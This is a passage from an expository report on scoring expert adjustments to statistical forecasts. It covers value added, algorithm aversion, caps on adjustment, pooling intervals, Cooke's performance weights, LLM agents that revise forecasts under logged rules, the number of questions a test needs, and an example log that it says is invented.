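Each term is the procedure's Brier score minus the adjusted forecast's. A positive $V$ means the adjustments helped. Questions the expert did not adjust add zero.

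### Why the unadjusted questions count

Experts don't choose at random which forecasts to change. Feddersen cites studies of a British healthcare company whose managers were good at choosing inaccurate forecasts to revise. This skill is useful, but it makes simple comparisons between adjusted forecasts and those left alone misleading.

Suppose a procedure has an average Brier score of 0.20 over 100 questions, with 0.35 on the 20 hardest and 0.1625 on the other 80. An expert adjusts the forecasts on the 20 hardest questions and improves their average score by 0.05, to 0.30. Someone who compares that 0.30 with the 0.1625 on the unadjusted forecasts would wrongly conclude that her adjustments do harm.

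Comparing the two forecasts only on the questions she adjusted avoids that mistake but overstates how much she helps the team overall. Her adjustments improved those 20 forecasts by 0.05 on average, which is only 0.01 when averaged over all 100 questions. A colleague who adjusts all 100 forecasts and improves them by 0.02 on average helps the team twice as much, although his average gain per adjusted question is less than half of hers. The team also can't assume that she would do as well if she adjusted everything, because she may have had news about those 20 questions and nothing to add on the rest.

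Scoring only the adjusted questions also leaves out cases where the expert missed a chance to improve the forecast. If she overlooked a developer's announcement of a delay, for example, her record should include the forecast she left unchanged.

### Caps and algorithm aversion

A forecasting procedure is only useful if people keep using it. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose a model over their own judgement when they knew nothing about its record. People who had seen the model make mistakes were much more likely to prefer a person's forecasts, even if they had also seen the model beat that person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

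*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. This may be compatible with the 2015 results, since those participants also favoured the model until they saw it err. A published AI forecast will be wrong at some point, so its owners should expect pressure to drop it after the first large error.

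People are much more willing to use a model if they can change its forecasts a little. In a 2016 study, Dietvorst and colleagues told 816 online participants that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average, then had them choose between using the model and relying only on their own forecasts.

| Largest change allowed to the model's forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
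| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

Almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when their adjustments were capped at 2 points as when they were capped at 10. This fits *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), which lists a desire for agency among the causes of the aversion. People seem to want some say in the forecast and to be satisfied with very little.

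In another experiment, participants made one round of forecasts, learned how accurate they had been and then chose a method for a second round. The average error was 17.9 points for those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 points, 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely, 18.2 for those who used the model alone and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement. Participants chose these methods themselves, so the differences may partly reflect who chose each one. But the type of adjustment offered was assigned at random, and participants offered capped adjustment did better than those offered free adjustment.

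But the cap did not clearly beat the model alone. The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance, and in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods, the unadjusted model did at least as well. The cap helped mainly by getting people to use the model and keeping their forecasts close to the model's. The participants also had no information that the model lacked, and none of the studies tested professional forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a tight cap may not help when experts know something important.

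If the procedure's probability is exactly right, an adjustment capped at 10 points can worsen the expected Brier score by at most $0.1^2 = 0.01$. But if a published result has just settled a question as yes and the procedure still gives 60%, the expert can only say 70%, which scores 0.09 instead of 0. The written rules should therefore lift the cap for such results. Feddersen notes that overly restrictive software can lead people to make larger and more harmful adjustments.

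### Averages

A new team that averages the two forecasts by default still has to decide what to average, and the obvious method works poorly for intervals.

Suppose a procedure's 90% interval for some milestone is 2027 to 2029 and an expert's is 2031 to 2033. Averaging the endpoints gives 2029 to 2031, which is as narrow as either interval and covers almost none of the dates in them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this a common and rather severe mistake, although some researchers recommend the method. Averaging the probabilities that the two forecasts give to each year instead produces a range from 2027 to 2033, which shows the disagreement.

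Averaging probabilities can also produce a better central estimate. Cooke and his co-authors describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was quite close to the true number, 200.

McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, review proofs that averaging well-calibrated distributions gives a combined forecast that is too spread out. For example, if two calibrated forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 80% because of independent evidence, their average is 80%, but the combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. In practice, experts' intervals are usually too narrow, so the extra spread often corrects an error. An expert and a trend line also share much of their evidence, so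 their average is less overcautious than the one in this example.

### Weights that experts earn

A team can test its experts first and weight them by the results, instead of weighting everyone equally. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, in the 1980s. Governments and researchers have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

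Each expert answers a set of calibration questions from her own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. She gives three numbers for each quantity, her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, and let $s_1$ to $s_4$ be the shares of answers that actually fall in each range. With $N$ questions, her calibration score is

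$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{j=1}^{4} s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right).$$

The sum is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a sum at least this large, so a higher score is better.

The information score rewards narrow forecasts. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that contains all plausible answers. If $r_j$ is the fraction of that range that lies in the expert's $j$th range, the score is

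$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{r_j},$$

averaged over the questions. Her weight is proportional to $C \times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a threshold.

In a ten-question example, one expert's 90% intervals miss three answers, one below and two above. Of the other seven answers, four fall below her median and three above, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.31. Another expert's intervals miss five answers, two below and three above. Of the other five, three fall below his median and two above, and his score is about 0.014. He can't make up for this by giving narrower intervals. On a background range of 0 to 100, narrowing an interval from 40–60 to 45–55 raises the information score only from about 1.15 to 1.76, while his calibration score is 22 times lower than hers. With only ten questions, she passes comfortably even though her 90% intervals contained just 70% of the answers.

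Cooke and his co-authors collected 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom would fail the calibration test at the 5% level. They weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's calibration questions, then scored the combined forecast on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The resulting forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but considerably narrower.

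Those results would be hard to explain if the differences between experts were just luck. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

However, Cooke is evaluating his own method, and McAndrew and colleagues report that advanced weighting schemes have generally brought only marginal gains over equal weights. Weights can also depend heavily on which questions the analyst asks. In one study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which of the 16 questions were used to set them. Writing good calibration questions takes time, and Cooke and his co-authors say that finding qualified analysts is even harder.

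A team that forecasts AI benchmarks could find suitable calibration questions, because new scores come out every few months. It could also add the locked procedure to the panel and weight it by the same rules as the human forecasters. The method is much less convincing for distant milestones, because the calibration questions would have to be about something else. The forecasters who best predicted Active Site's laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

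### Letting experts choose only the inputs

A team can also let experts set the model's inputs but not change its output. This keeps the forecasts consistent with one another, but a small change to an input can move many forecasts at once. If an expert shortens the doubling time of the time horizon from 131 to 100 days, the forecast horizon is 1.8 times as long as originally forecast for one year ahead and 3.3 times as long for two years ahead.

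Feddersen ran a similar test with about 230 online participants, who reviewed a model's 14-day sales forecasts for food products at Walmart. One group saw only the forecasts. Another also saw how the model built them from a general level, a weekly pattern, a yearly pattern and special events. A third group could also change those components, for example by raising the effect of every Monday. The error ratio in the table is the participants' error divided by the model's, so a ratio above 1 means the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

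| What participants could see and change | Share of forecasts adjusted | Average error ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Components visible | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Components visible and adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 |

The average ratios didn't differ significantly, but the third group's results varied most. Its members adjusted fewer forecasts, but some made enormous changes when they did. Results varied least when participants could see the components but not change them, although participants were happiest with the version that had no explanation.

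Feddersen acknowledges that the experiment was close to a worst case. Participants had no outside information, earned a bonus for improving on the model and had little time to learn the software. Trained experts would probably do better. Still, a team that lets experts set inputs should show them the resulting forecasts immediately and limit how far each input can move.

### Language models that revise a forecast

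A language model can also make the adjustments, under rules that require it to record them. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the travel company Trip.com. A statistical model called TimesFM produces a baseline forecast. A language model then looks for reasons to revise it, using a holiday calendar, past sales and notes on its own earlier mistakes.

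The language model can revise the forecast only by multiplying, adding to or limiting the values over a range of dates, replacing the values on particular days, or applying a list of such changes. The software blocks any change to past data or to the baseline. Each revision needs evidence and a stated confidence, and the language model is instructed to skip any event that the baseline already reflects, so that the event isn't counted twice.

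The researchers tested the system on daily ticket sales for one air route in China. During the nine days of the 2026 Spring Festival, revising the forecasts cut the average error from 857 to 102, in units the company had rescaled. Prophet, a second statistical model that was given information about holidays, had an error of 507.

Over a longer test of 126 days with four holidays, the revisions cut the average error from 260 to 186, about the same as Prophet's 183. The published figures imply that on the 106 ordinary days, the average error was about 205 for the revised forecast, 204 for the baseline and 153 for Prophet. The system greatly improved the forecast where it had evidence but barely changed it on the other days, when a better baseline would have helped more than any of its revisions.

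The language model forecast Spring Festival sales accurately mostly by copying the previous year's sales for the same part of the holiday. A fixed rule could do that too, but Liao and colleagues didn't test one, so it is unclear whether the task needed a language model. They also acknowledge that they have no large benchmark. In a small test, giving the model the notes on earlier mistakes made one week's forecast slightly worse and the next week's clearly better.

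The log is the part most worth copying. One entry lists 15 to 23 February as working days before the holiday, and the next lists those dates as the holiday itself. A reader can quickly spot this error in the log but could not have found it from the final forecast alone.

An AI forecasting team could use the same design to adjust benchmark forecasts after developers make announcements. Deciding how large each adjustment should be would be difficult. Spring Festival comes every year, so last year's sales give a good estimate of its effect, but most AI announcements have no such precedent. The team should score the adjusted forecasts against the baseline on every question, as it would with a human expert's adjustments.

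### How many questions the test needs

Let $\delta$ be the true improvement in the average Brier score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores on each question. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is about 71. An improvement of 0.02 needs about 441.

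An improvement of 0.05 is large. Suppose an expert moves every forecast from 70% to 90%, and 90% is the correct probability each time. She improves the expected score by 0.04, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.12, so she also needs about 71 questions to detect the improvement. If she instead moves every forecast from 85% to the correct 90%, she needs about 1,130. A tight cap on adjustments therefore limits the harm they can do but also makes it nearly impossible to learn whether they help.

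The formula assumes independent questions, and in AI forecasting one model release can decide a dozen of them. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the team has to multiply $n$ by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten questions per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. This raises the 71 questions to about 263 (in 27 groups) and the 441 to about 1,630 (in more than 160 groups).

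Asking more questions about each release barely helps, because the team still needs at least $n\rho$ groups, which is $71 \times 0.3 \approx 21$. If five releases a year determine the answers to most of the questions, a team with ten questions per release needs more than five years to detect even the large improvement, and by then its experts and its procedure will probably have changed. The team would do better to add questions that don't depend on the same releases, such as those about chip shipments, company revenue or new regulations, or to pool its log with those of other teams. But a result from questions about chip shipments may not apply to questions about benchmarks.

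Until it has enough questions to tell whether adjustments help, the team should publish the value added with an interval. After 20 independent questions, an average improvement of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.12. The adjustments could be very good or slightly harmful, so this evidence is too weak to justify abolishing or expanding them. The team should also fix the number of questions before it starts, because checking after every result and stopping at the first significant one produces false positives far more than 5% of the time.

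### An example log

This log is invented, including the benchmark. The expert's reason is a change in the testing rules, which the procedure's data can't yet reflect.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will any AI system score at least 80% on Benchmark X by 30 June 2026? |
| Procedure output | 62%, timestamped 2 March 2026 |
| Expert's forecast before seeing the output | 85% |
| Adjusted forecast | 80%, submitted 3 March 2026 |
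| Size of adjustment | +18 percentage points |
| Type of reason | Coming event |
| Reason | The benchmark's owners will triple the computing budget for each attempt on 1 May |
| Evidence | The owners' announcement of 20 February, and earlier tests in which a tripled budget added about 6 points |
| Official forecast | Procedure output, as stated in advance |
| Outcome | No. The best score was 78% |
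| Release that decided the question | One model released on 12 May, which also decided three other questions |
| Procedure's Brier score | $0.62^2 = 0.384$ |
| Adjusted forecast's Brier score | $0.80^2 = 0.640$ |
| Forecast value added | $0.384 - 0.640 = -0.256$ |
| Note after scoring | The owners postponed the larger budget until July |

Because the team kept all three forecasts, it can also calculate how other rules would have scored. Averaging the procedure's 62% and the expert's first forecast of 85% would have scored 0.540. Capping the adjustment at 10 points would have given a forecast of 72%, which would have scored 0.518. The figure for the cap is only a rough guide, because people given a cap don't simply adjust as they otherwise would and stop at the limit. In the maths-test experiment, participants with a cap of 10 points moved the model's forecasts by 5 points on average, while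 those with a cap of 5 moved them by only 2.6.

The adjustment made this forecast much worse, but the expert's estimate of how a larger budget affects scores may still be right. Her mistake was to treat an announced date as certain. If the log contains several more adjustments that failed because an event was delayed, the team can ask its experts to give a separate probability that the event will happen on time.
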